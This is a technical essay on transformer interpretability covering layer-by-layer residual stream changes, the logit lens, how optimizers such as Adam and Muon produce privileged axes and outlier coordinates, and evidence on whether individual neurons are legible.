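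Later layers' outputs don't always grow in proportion to the state. In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) compared the length of each layer's output with the length of the state in Llama 3.1 70B. The ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply near the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. They point out that all layers write outputs of similar length before training, so later layers have to learn larger weights to have the same relative effect, which weight decay discourages. If they are right, weight decay makes later layers' changes to the state relatively smaller, but not by dividing one computation evenly among the layers. They didn't train a model without weight decay to check this explanation.

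The logit lens starts to approach the model's final prediction at about the depth where the steps become smaller. Before the midpoint, most layers partly erase what is in the state, and after it they mostly strengthen it. Skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on the processing of later tokens, but it did affect the current prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the second half mainly refines the next-word probabilities. This change of task may produce both the small steps and the readable states, so finding them together doesn't show that one causes the other.

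Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, measured how far each layer turns the state in several model families. In the 24-layer Pythia 410M, the first and last layers turned it by nearly 90 degrees, and most layers in between turned it by roughly 26 degrees. About 99.6 percent of tokens followed this pattern. For the rest, usually the first tokens of documents, the state stopped changing early.

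Turns of 26 degrees are too large to guarantee that the unembedding can decode the states, since four in the same direction would add up to more than a right angle. In deeper Pythia models, the turns in the middle layers were smaller, roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers, as expected for a continuous flow. Successive steps in a smooth flow should also point in similar directions, but Liu and colleagues found that the directions of neighboring updates were only weakly related, so the states follow a jagged path of fairly small steps.

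### Averaging instead of flowing

If the layers aren't approximating a flow, extra depth might help by averaging out errors. Suppose each of L layers makes its own estimate of the whole change the state needs, and adds 1/L of it. Let A be the average squared error of one estimate, and C the average product of the errors of two different layers. The expected squared error of the total is then

C + (A − C)/L

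With A = 1 and C = 0.2, the error is 1 for one layer, 0.4 for an average of four and 0.22 for an average of 48. Averaging can't remove the part of the error that the layers share.

Liu and colleagues compared the averaging account with the flow account by fitting about 200 results from DeepMind's Chinchilla language models. The part of the loss that depended on depth fell roughly as 1/L (the fitted exponent was 1.2 ± 0.3). In small networks trained to imitate a smooth flow, the exponent rose to about 3 as training converged. In those trained to imitate a network with independent weights in every layer, the exponent stayed near 1, and the updates pointed in weakly related directions, as they do in language models. Liu and colleagues therefore favor averaging, though they can't exclude other mechanisms with the same results. They also allow that layers may form groups with different functions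 and average only within a group.

In *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention*, Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied why layers would end up doing similar work. Their small attention-only models had to find the two examples in a text most similar to a query and average their labels. With ordinary softmax attention, each layer could pick out relevant examples by itself, and the loss above a floor fell roughly as 1/L, where L is the number of layers. With linear attention, the loss stopped improving after one or two layers. Every layer in the main softmax version reads the same fixed context, so the order of the layers doesn't matter. In real transformers the order does matter, especially for the early layers.

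Averaging could make intermediate states legible without smooth weights or a smooth path. If each layer adds a noisy version of the same answer in the same coordinates, the sum halfway through the network already points toward that answer, with more noise than the final sum. Logit lens predictions would then improve gradually even if no layer corrected earlier layers' errors. Skip connections would be essential because they add up the estimates, but weight decay would have no special role.

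Other evidence also suggests that deeper models mostly spread similar computation over more layers. Csordás and colleagues fitted linear maps that predicted the states of Qwen 2.5 14B from those of the shallower 1.5B model. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the larger model resembles a stretched version of the smaller one. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) reports a related pattern in 26 protein models, so the pattern is not specific to human language. In those models, a subset of layers often did most of the computation needed for downstream tasks, and the rest made small refinements.

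### The vanishing input

The idea that each layer makes only a small change doesn't predict that the input word largely disappears from GPT-2's readouts after one layer. In *interpreting GPT*, nostalgebraist had expected the readouts to switch gradually from the input word to the next word around the middle of the network.

Part of the jump came from measuring it with KL divergence. From a distribution P to a distribution Q, this is

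KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w)/Q(w)), summed over words w

It becomes very large when Q gives almost no probability to a word that P considers likely. This happens with the readout of the raw embedding, which puts nearly all its probability on the input word. Here is a made-up example with only two words, the input word and the next word, using natural logarithms.

| Readout | Probability of input word | KL(final‖readout) | KL(input‖readout) |
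|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 0.999999999 | 18.3 | 0 |
| After one layer | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.1 |
| Final | 0.1 | 0 | 2.3 |

The first layer seems to make 90 percent of the change when measured against the final distribution, but barely any when measured against the input, and its readout still gives the input word a probability of 0.9. KL divergence isn't a distance, because its value depends on the order of the two distributions and can exceed the sum of the divergences through a third. Here, the divergences from the final distribution to the first layer and from the first layer to the input total 3.5, while the direct divergence from the final distribution to the input is 18.3.

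nostalgebraist's later plots, which used the input as the reference, still showed a jump, but a smaller one. The input word fell quickly in rank, though it often stayed in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257. GPT-2 preserved the first "plasma" in the repeated-phrase example especially well, which may be how it could copy the word later. nostalgebraist suggested that early layers preserve rare or surprising words, but the pieces of "GPT" in another passage were not preserved this way.

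The remaining jump seems to be real, because the first layer turns the state a long way in Pythia 410M and models perform badly without their first block. Normalization makes such a jump easy if the embedding has a small norm, because a block's output doesn't shrink along with its input and can outweigh the embedding when the two are added. The idea that each layer changes the state only slightly may therefore apply to most of the middle layers, but not to the first.

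### Smooth states and legible states

Measuring how far the state moves at each layer can't replace a readout, because the size of the step doesn't show whether the state is readable. In the three-number version of the toy model, a network could change smoothly by increasing the third number slightly at each layer, but the unembedding doesn't read that number. A larger change can be readable. A block that changes (2, 0) to (0, 2) turns the state by 90 degrees, but the unembedding gives "cat" before the block and "dog" after it, and both may correctly describe what the model is using.

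*Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence about when intermediate states become readable. Models were given short family stories ending in a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", where the next word is a family relation. They had to combine between 2 and 10 relations to find it. Across several model families, the logit lens gave words for family relations a high probability only from about two-thirds of the way through the layers. This depth differed considerably between model families, although their architectures are similar. It was earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models.

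In some of the larger models, the right answer appeared several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Csordás and colleagues had found no such effect, and neither had *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (Hu, Zhou and Zhang, 2025). Curth and colleagues attribute the difference to their more controlled task and to measuring a single answer token instead of averaging over many.

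States can also become less readable in the last layers. On the stories with 10 relations, the logit lens found the right answer up to 50 percent of the time in the middle layers of Phi-4-Reasoning, but only 10 percent of the time at the last layer. The model often predicted a blank line to fill in instead, perhaps partly because it was trained on a different prompt format.

Curth and colleagues then trained GPT-2 and Pythia models further on the stories. When they updated all the weights, family words became readable at much earlier layers, particularly in the larger models, but the models lost their general language ability. When they made only restricted changes to the attention weights, the models learned the task and the words became readable at about the same depth as before. The architecture, including the skip connections, was the same in both cases, so the difference in depth came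 from how the models were trained.

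## The optimizer and the coordinate axes

Rotating the whole residual stream doesn't change the logit lens's readouts, so the direction of the coordinate axes matters mainly to researchers who want to interpret the individual numbers in a state. Whether those numbers have any special status depends largely on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates.

### Why the axes should be arbitrary

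The shared rotation from *SliceGPT* leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged because each matrix A that reads a state x absorbs the reverse rotation Rᵀ, which cancels the rotation R of the state:

(ARᵀ)(Rx) = Ax

There are two small exceptions. LayerNorm subtracts the mean, and most normalization layers have separate learned gains, which tie those layers to particular axes during training.

The training loss therefore depends very little on orientation. With randomly oriented axes, a feature would spread over all d coordinates and contribute about 1/√d of its length to each, or 3 percent in a stream with 1,280 coordinates. But earlier work had found that a few coordinates in large transformers hold values up to 20 times larger than any others. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) followed up on this finding in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*. A typical layer of their own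 200-million-parameter model had 20 to 60 such outlier coordinates out of 1,280.

They measured the effect with kurtosis, which is large when a few numbers are much more extreme than the rest:

kurtosis = average of (xᵢ − μ)⁴ / (average of (xᵢ − μ)²)²

Here xᵢ is one coordinate of a state and μ is the mean of all its coordinates. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3. States in randomly oriented axes should have a kurtosis close to 3, because each coordinate is then a sum of many small random contributions. If only one of 1,280 coordinates were nonzero, the kurtosis would be about 1,280. Some papers subtract 3 and call the result excess kurtosis.

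In the 200-million-parameter model, kurtosis was far above 3. When Elhage and colleagues applied a random rotation to the same states, kurtosis fell to almost exactly 3. The stream therefore has a privileged basis, at least in the sense that values along its own axes are more extreme than values along random directions.

### How Adam depends on the axes

Adam, to which AdamW adds weight decay, changes each weight by

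−η m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of that weight's gradient, v is a running average of the gradient's square, and ε is a tiny constant. Dividing by √v gives weights with small gradients larger steps than they would otherwise get. On the very first step √v equals the size of the gradient, so all weights move by the same amount and only the gradient's signs matter.

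If two weights have the gradient (3, 1), gradient descent subtracts a multiple of (3, 1), while Adam's first step subtracts a multiple of (1, 1). If we rotate the coordinates by 45 degrees, the same gradient becomes (1.41, 2.83). Adam again subtracts a multiple of (1, 1), which is a multiple of (1, 0) in the original coordinates.

| Optimizer | Step in the original coordinates | Step in the rotated coordinates, turned back |
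|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Adam, first step | (1, 1) | (1.41, 0) |

Gradient descent is rotation-equivariant, meaning rotating the starting weights rotates the result. Adam isn't, and its two steps here point 45 degrees apart. Weight decay doesn't change this, because it shrinks all weights by the same proportion in any coordinates.

The example shows that Adam can favor the axes in which a program happens to store the weights. It doesn't explain why some coordinates become so extreme, which researchers still don't fully understand.

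### Evidence that Adam is responsible

Elhage and colleagues checked other causes first. They replaced LayerNorm with a version that doesn't subtract the mean and has a single learned gain shared by all coordinates. The outliers remained and were, if anything, slightly more extreme.

Rounding was another possible cause. Computers lose precision when they add small numbers to large ones, so a network might do better by keeping large and small features in separate coordinates. But randomly rotating the trained model changed its loss only slightly, much less than training from a different random seed did.

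They then trained two models with fixed random rotations wherever a layer reads from the stream or writes to it. One model used the same rotation everywhere, and the other used a different one for each read and write. Both learned as well as the ordinary model, and kurtosis in both streams was almost exactly 3. In the model with the shared rotation, the outliers reappeared in the rotated coordinates in which all its layers computed. In the other model, whose layers had no axes in common, only slight traces remained. So the outliers seem to develop when many layers store their weights in the same axes.

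The model with different rotations differs from the scrambled network in the first section. Its layers use different coordinates internally, but its skip connections still carry one stream in a single set of coordinates, so the logit lens should work on it.

Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the strongest remaining operation that depends on the axes. A later experiment compared optimizers on a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories. Excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 throughout training with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which is gradient descent on small batches of data. SGD used momentum, which keeps the method rotation-equivariant. It took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so undertraining can't explain the missing outliers.

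*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found the same contrast in a GPT-2 model with 130 million parameters. It also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random rotation, computes Adam's step there, and rotates the step back. This keeps Adam's separate step sizes but applies them along randomly rotated axes instead of the stream's own. The models in the table use a modified softmax that lets an attention head attend to nothing, and the SGD models trained for eight times as long.

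| Optimizer | Normalization gains | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | One shared | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | One shared | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum | One shared | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | One shared | 3.0 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | One per coordinate | 380.9 | 26.7 |

OrthoAdam removed the outliers while barely raising perplexity, which is strong evidence that Adam's dependence on the axes produces them and that the model can perform almost as well without them. But Adam isn't the only possible source, because the outliers came back when each coordinate had its own gain, and also when the model used the ordinary softmax. In longer runs with the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam's remaining outliers were mostly at the first position in the text, where kurtosis was 446, compared with 20 elsewhere.

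He, Noci and colleagues (2024) report in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training* that normalization contributes to outliers even without separate gains. They built a transformer block without the usual normalization layers and trained it with Adam. At 7 billion parameters, its kurtosis peaked below 10, while that of a standard model exceeded 600. (Their definition of kurtosis has a minimum of 1, so their numbers aren't comparable with the others here.) When they kept normalization and changed the optimizer to SOAP, which runs Adam in rotated coordinates derived from the gradients, the kurtosis of a standard 125-million-parameter model fell from 61.4 to 5.1. They conclude that normalization and coordinate-wise step sizes together cause extreme outliers. This is consistent with the earlier LayerNorm experiment, which only exchanged one kind of normalization for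 another.

### A test for any optimizer

The stream isn't the only part of a transformer with a rotation symmetry. Whenever a model uses two matrices U and V only through their product UVᵀ, rotating both by the same matrix Q changes nothing:

(UQ)(VQ)ᵀ = UQQᵀVᵀ = UVᵀ

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, works out which optimizers respect this symmetry. Rotating the factors turns each gradient G into GQ, so an equivariant optimizer's step Φ(G) must become Φ(G)Q. Singh shows that a rule using only the current gradient satisfies this exactly when it has the form

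Φ(G) = H(GGᵀ)G

where H is a matrix that depends only on GGᵀ. The rotation leaves GGᵀ unchanged, because (GQ)(GQ)ᵀ = GGᵀ, so H stays the same and the factor G supplies the rotation. For gradient descent, H simply multiplies by the learning rate. Adam fails because it squares the gradient's entries one by one, and a rotation changes those squares.

Singh sorted nine optimizers this way. Gradient descent, Muon, Shampoo and scalar-Adam, a version of Adam with one step size for all weights, are equivariant. Adam, RMSProp, signum, Lion and Adafactor are not. Singh then tested all nine on recovering a 40-by-40 matrix of rank 3 from measurements that infinitely many matrices would fit. Every run with an equivariant optimizer came closer to the true matrix than any run with the others. The largest error among the equivariant runs was 0.313, and the smallest among the rest was 0.337.

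Equivariance explains only part of the difference between the optimizers. Adam's average error was 0.570 and scalar-Adam's was 0.201. A version of Adam that restored the symmetry but kept different step sizes for different rows closed about 30 percent of that gap. On larger matrices, Shampoo and signum no longer fit clearly into their groups.

The query-key product in attention, W_QᵀW_K, has the same symmetry. Singh trained pairs of small transformers on addition modulo 47. The two models in a pair computed the same function at the start and saw the same data in the same order, but one had its query and key matrices rotated. With Adam, they diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the difference between their query-key products was 56 percent as large as the product itself. With SGD and scalar-Adam, the pairs differed by no more than rounding errors would produce. With Muon,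 the pairs drifted apart later in training, but so did pairs of Muon runs that differed only by a tiny random change to the weights.

Most of these tasks are small. The transformers in the main test had two layers, though Singh also confirmed the split at the width of the smallest GPT-2. The symmetry in this test lies inside the attention heads, not in the residual stream. So the result shows that which of several equivalent solutions Adam reaches depends on the axes, but the test doesn't measure Adam's effect on the residual stream.

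### How much the axes mean

Kaul and colleagues suspect that outlier coordinates, which hold extreme values, don't correspond to any feature of the text, because the same coordinates are extreme whatever the input.

de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, tested meaning more directly in 12 models from six families. If axes are arbitrary, two separately trained models have no reason to agree on them. The researchers ran pairs of models on the same 627 sentences and recorded each coordinate of the stream after every block. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most strongly correlated coordinate in the other, then measured the correlation again on sentences they had held back. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's states, which preserves all distances between states and changes only the axes.

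The average correlation was 0.27 with the models' own axes and 0.25 with random ones, a small difference that had the same sign in all 12 comparisons. The models' own axes also did slightly better than random ones at matching brain scans of people reading the sentences and properties such as grammaticality or how pleasant a word's meaning is. But the models' own axes did much worse than the best rotation the researchers could find. De Varda and colleagues therefore call the axes partially canonical.

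A random direction in the stream is almost as informative as one of the model's own coordinates, so most of what the states represent does not lie along the axes. For someone hoping to read the stream one coordinate at a time, this matters more than the coordinates' small advantage. That advantage is unlikely to come only from the most extreme states, because the researchers left out the first token of each sentence and final punctuation, whose states were often far longer than others and had inflated the results.

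Training produces most of the effect. In Pythia models of five sizes, the advantage of the models' own axes averaged 0.003 before training, too little to distinguish from zero, and 0.014 after training. De Varda and colleagues suggest Adam as one possible source. Adam scales the update to each MLP output weight separately. If a few neurons then supply most of what a stream coordinate receives, the coordinate may respond to the same things as those neurons. They didn't compare optimizers to test this. The same measurement on matched models trained with Adam and with SGD would show whether Adam gives the axes meaning as well as extreme values.

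### What Muon would change

Besides Inkling, the large models trained with Muon include GLM-4.5, GLM-5, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026). Muon averages recent gradients into a matrix M and factors it as M = UΣVᵀ, where U and V contain directions and the singular values in Σ give the strength of M along each pair of directions. It then sets all the nonzero strengths to 1 and uses UVᵀ as the step. Rotating M rotates the directions but doesn't change the strengths, so the step rotates too. In Singh's form, H is (GGᵀ)^(−1/2).

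If Muon trained every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream, and nothing else depended on the axes, no stream coordinate should end up special. The initial weights are usually drawn from a distribution that favors no direction, and an equivariant optimizer like Muon doesn't introduce a preference.

MLP neurons are different because the activation function acts on each one separately. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), ReLU sets the negative number to zero and returns (1, 0). If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become (1.41, 0), ReLU changes nothing, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (Lau and Su, 2026) therefore treats the hidden neurons of an MLP as a set that can be reordered but not rotated. The neuron axes stay privileged under any optimizer, but this doesn't establish whether each neuron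 has one main job.

Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) point out in *MuonIO* that standard Muon implementations still train the embedding and the unembedding with AdamW. The embedding writes the first state into the residual stream and the unembedding reads the last one, so AdamW still acts along the stream's axes at both ends. Normalization gains also need another optimizer, because Muon works only on matrices.

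These exceptions matter a lot for outliers. Park, Lee and colleagues trained models with 1.4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (2025).

| Training method | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings | 1,575.12 |
| Muon for the embeddings as well | 361.35 |
| Muon, with Adam for the embeddings and two changes to the architecture | 0.04 |

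The two changes were a single normalization gain for all coordinates and an extra trainable matrix next to each embedding matrix, which spreads outliers over many coordinates. With only one of the changes, excess kurtosis was 67 or 703, depending on which one was made. Switching to the standard Muon recipe therefore leaves most of the outliers in place, and removing them also requires changing the gains and embeddings. Park and colleagues trained models with the full recipe on a trillion tokens, and no outliers appeared. The models still attended heavily to particular tokens, which suggests that this attention pattern doesn't by itself cause outliers, despite the softmax result from Kaul and colleagues.

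Developers may soon stop using Adam for the embeddings, to save memory and improve accuracy. Ma and colleagues replace it with a rule that divides each token's averaged gradient by its own length. Rotating the stream doesn't change that length, so the rule is equivariant to such rotations. In a model with a billion parameters, it halved the optimizer memory for the two embedding matrices and improved perplexity. Lau and Su derive similar rules from the symmetries and report lower loss in several models.

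Changing the optimizer late in training probably does less, because an equivariant optimizer doesn't tend to remove a preference that earlier training created. In the fine-tuning experiments of *Advancing Model Refinement* (2026), kurtosis differed little between Adam and Muon, and it was lower with Muon on only four of the eight benchmarks.

Losing the stream's privileged axes would do little harm to legibility. Methods that inspect single stream coordinates would lose the slight advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured. The change in axes would not affect the logit lens, and fitted lenses might benefit, since extreme coordinates made it harder to apply one layer's tuned lens to another layer in Pythia 12B. Muon could still affect the states in other ways, for instance by changing which features a model learns.

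### Muon's features

*Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam* (Ruan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared models trained with Muon and Adam, using the same architecture, data and training budget. The GPT-2 models trained with Muon were better at predicting text with typing errors and did better after further training on instructions. Image models trained with Muon showed similar advantages on corrupted photographs and new classification tasks.

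The advantage isn't universal. Gradient descent tends to learn the strongest pattern in the data first, while Muon learns strong and weak ones at similar speeds. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (2026) found that, when trained on digit images with an added pixel that indicated the label, the Muon model relied on the pixel earlier and more heavily. The paper concludes that neither optimizer always handles such misleading features better, because the outcome depends on the data.

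Robust or transferable features aren't necessarily legible. Rotating the residual stream would preserve robustness and transferability while changing what every coordinate holds. A model could also resist typing errors using features that nobody can describe.

Ruan and colleagues also measured how many directions the states use. Their measure, effective rank, equals k when the states spread evenly over k directions. Averaged over GPT-2's layers, it was 16.0 with Muon and 11.1 with Adam. Using more directions may help with new tasks, but it could equally make the states harder to summarize. Outliers may explain part of the gap, since a few huge coordinates lower the effective rank by themselves.

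One of their measurements comes closer to decoding. They trained a tuned lens for each layer and calculated how far the correct token's score was above that of its strongest competitor. This margin was larger with Muon in most layers of GPT-2. But the Muon models were also better at predicting text, and a better model should have larger margins even if its states are no easier to read. Like the separately fitted probes of Han and colleagues, these lenses can't show whether Muon keeps the states closer to the unembedding's coordinates. Testing that would require applying the plain logit lens to Adam and Muon models with the same final loss.

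## Architecture and the legibility of individual neurons

MLP neurons keep their axes under any optimizer, but this doesn't guarantee that a neuron's function can be described. In image networks, Bau (2017) scored units against a broad set of visual concepts and found single units significantly more interpretable than random mixtures of units. But many neurons still seemed to respond to unrelated things, and much of the field turned to sparse autoencoders. These are separate networks that re-express a model's activity as a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

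Cammarata argues that researchers can skip this step and study the neurons directly. Cammarata starts from the improved version of InceptionV1, in which nearly every last-layer neuron became easy to interpret.

### What changed in the image model

Cammarata describes the improvements as changes designers made to help deep layers learn better. Skip connections and batch normalization, which rescales each unit's activity during training, are obvious candidates because InceptionV1 has neither. But the comparison can't separate their effects from those of the other improvements.

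The tools for examining neurons changed too. Researchers often study a neuron by starting with an image of random noise and adjusting it until the neuron responds as strongly as possible. According to Leiphone's Chinese news report *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, this procedure tends to add fur and whiskers because the training photographs contain so many animals. Cammarata's team kept the procedure closer to the activity that real images produce, and also looked at what pushes a neuron furthest in the negative direction.

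With these tools, many more neurons became readable even in the original InceptionV1, so better tools account for part of the improvement. They probably don't account for all of it, because Cammarata reports that the original architecture still produces messy deep layers when retrained. Deciding whether a neuron is "easily interpretable" also involves a lot of personal judgment.

### Overflow or superposition

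If superposition causes neurons to respond to several things, a network that runs out of neurons makes unrelated things share them, in nearly arbitrary combinations. Cammarata instead proposes that flaws in the architecture made InceptionV1's late layers overflow, and that their neurons kept spreading from their original subject to neighboring ones, a process Cammarata calls recursive generalization. In a language model, for example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

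If a shortage of neurons caused the mixing, it should have mostly remained when the architecture improved but the number of neurons stayed the same. Instead, it nearly disappeared. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all broadly legible, though neurons in the smaller ones covered coarser concepts, such as cars in general instead of particular kinds of car. The legibility of the smallest models makes it harder to defend superposition by arguing that the improved network uses its neurons more efficiently.

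Leiphone describes a more extreme test in which Cammarata cut one early layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retrained the network from scratch. All ten neurons were interpretable. One of them, which detected curves and rings, replaced ten detectors for curves at different angles.

This is weaker evidence against superposition than it looks, because superposition depends on many directions being almost at right angles. Two random directions in d dimensions have a cosine of about 1/√d, which is 0.05 for 480 neurons but 0.32 for 10. Shrinking the layer therefore makes features interfere about seven times as much, and curve features would interfere often because curves appear in nearly every photograph. Merging related features may work better under those conditions.

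Cammarata also reinterprets the two most famous examples. The neuron that responded to cat faces and car fronts turns out to detect a V shape, which also appears in fox faces and jets of water, while round shapes push it negative. In the other, a car detector seemed to store its signal in a set of dog neurons. Cammarata, who helped find that circuit in 2019, now reports that no later neuron reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit of that kind.

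Other work on the same network supports the older view. Gorton's *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* applied sparse autoencoders to the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into more specific features. Cammarata reportedly counters that autoencoder features respond several times more broadly than the neurons do, but this doesn't explain why the features filled gaps among the known curve detectors.

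Superposition may also occur in one part of a transformer and not in another. In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like it in the residual stream, where compression is needed much more, but not among the neurons. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much interference, and that correcting the errors would probably take more resources than superposition saved. If Linsefors is right, we can learn little from readable neurons about whether the stream's contents overlap.

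Recursive generalization also has a weakness, because a long enough chain of associations can connect almost anything. Leiphone gives the example of a neuron that responds first to rapeseed flowers, then to yellow things, round things, dogs in flower fields and finally broccoli. Someone who sees only the trained neuron could invent a plausible chain for any mixture of responses. A better check is to follow the neuron through training, as Cammarata did with the least legible neurons in the original architecture, because this shows whether each step happened in that order.

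### Neurons in language models

In many current language models, an MLP neuron multiplies two numbers that it computes from the state x:

activation = SiLU(g · x) × (u · x)

Here g and u are the neuron's two input vectors, and SiLU is a smooth function that lets positive numbers through and mostly blocks negative ones. The first factor acts as a gate, and the second can have either sign, so a neuron can add its output vector to the residual stream or subtract it. Cammarata counts these two cases, or poles, separately.

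In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of poles have one main job, another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. These numbers depend on how many weak activations one includes and what counts as one job. Earlier studies found neurons much harder to interpret. In Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model, the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability. In another study, GPT-4's explanations worked for under 2 percent of GPT-2's neurons.

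GPT-2 and Qwen3 both have skip connections and normalization, so merely having these features can't explain the difference between them. The models differ in size, training data and activation function, and the new audit used better tools. Running it on GPT-2 would show how much of the difference comes from the tools.

Tigges and colleagues tested neurons more systematically in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs called experts. Setting the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations to zero raised the loss by only 2.9 percent. Most of a neuron's influence came from the top and bottom 3 percent of its activations.

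Tigges and colleagues traced which earlier neurons caused each of these strong activations and which later neurons used it. They called the result a subcircuit and grouped similar subcircuits into modes. Most neurons had either a single mode or one that accounted for nearly all of their effect. For example, one neuron had a Colorado mode and a rare Tornado mode. They grant that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, but found that even these had only a few modes.

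They then had AI agents write a description of each neuron and tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model used the description to tell passages that activate the neuron from random text, with 95 percent accuracy.
- **Simulation.** They removed the neuron and substituted activations predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that a substitute could have repaired, in the range of strong activations.
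- **Writing.** A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy because random text rarely mentions Colorado. Simulation is harder because the description has to predict activity token by token. Neither result is directly comparable with the GPT-2 result, which used a different score.

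Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for small circuits instead of good descriptions. They asked which neurons in Llama 3.1 8B make a verb agree with its subject, as in "The parents are". Their measure m is the score of the correct verb form minus the score of the wrong one. To test a set of neurons C, they kept those neurons active and set all the others to their average values:

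faithfulness = (m with only C − m with no neurons) / (m of the full model − m with no neurons)

Suppose m is 5 for the full model, 1 with every neuron averaged, and 4.8 with only the circuit active. Faithfulness is then (4.8 − 1)/(5 − 1), or 0.95. They also ran the reverse test, averaging the circuit's neurons and leaving the rest alone. If the circuit is complete, m should fall to about 1.

Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons to get nearly perfect results on both tests. Earlier work had needed far larger circuits because it read the MLP's output, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Reading the neurons themselves made the circuits about 100 times smaller, and a better method of scoring each neuron's influence closed the remaining gap with sparse autoencoders. The model's weights and architecture stayed the same throughout, so these results are clear evidence that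 tools alone can make neurons look much more or less legible.

Looking at a neuron's output can also change whether it seems polysemantic. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their "John" neuron looks polysemantic from its inputs, and an automated description of when it activates doesn't mention John, but it outputs the same name each time. The 1 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that 99 percent of neurons respond to only one kind of text.

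Describable neurons can still form large circuits. Researchers usually have to change many neurons before a model gets a fact wrong, but Shone and Dunlap found that these neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact.

### Evidence on the other side

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) used human judgments to compare nine image models, including GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least, then chose which of two new images activated it more. The study collected more than 130,000 responses on 767 units.

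With real photographs as examples, people chose correctly about 80 percent of the time for every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Zimmermann and colleagues found no practically relevant differences between the models, although the models' accuracy at classifying images ranged from about 60 to 85 percent. People did somewhat worse on the newest designs, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, than on GoogLeNet. Yet Leiphone reports that Cammarata's team could read more than 99 percent of last-layer neurons in modern architectures, including ConvNeXt.

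Both findings can be right. A neuron that responded to cats and cars for unrelated reasons could still score well in the human study, because the examples would include both and a participant would recognize either one. The task measures how well examples predict a unit's response, and doesn't require one description to cover them all. The easiest version of the task also used the most and least activating images, and performance fell sharply when the images were less extreme.

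The studies also measured different units. Cammarata's figure is for the last layer, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled throughout the networks and included the outputs of skip-connection blocks. Those outputs can be coordinates of a running sum, and there is less reason to expect an individual meaning from such a coordinate than from a neuron. The human study therefore gives good reason to doubt that newer architectures are more legible in general, but it doesn't directly test the claim about last-layer neurons.

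The dispute over language models is partly about how many neurons matter at once. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons each of 23 open models had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9 percent, the rise in Goodfire's experiment.

| Model family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
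| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The share of neurons needed fell with size in all four families, but the larger Gemma model still needed more neurons in total than the smallest because it has 36 times as many. This is compatible with the agreement circuit of about 200 neurons, because Arora and colleagues preserved one contrast between two verb forms in simple sentences, whereas inneratom-ai preserved nearly everything the model predicts about ordinary text. Neither measurement shows whether the neurons have simple descriptions.

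inneratom-ai also disputes how to count. Goodfire's experiment left alone an additional expert that processes every token. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept from about 8 to 18 percent, although ranking all the neurons together brings the share needed down to 12 percent. Neurons in experts may also look selective because the router has already sorted the tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, sorting the tokens with a standard clustering method made neurons look almost as selective. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on what the token is.

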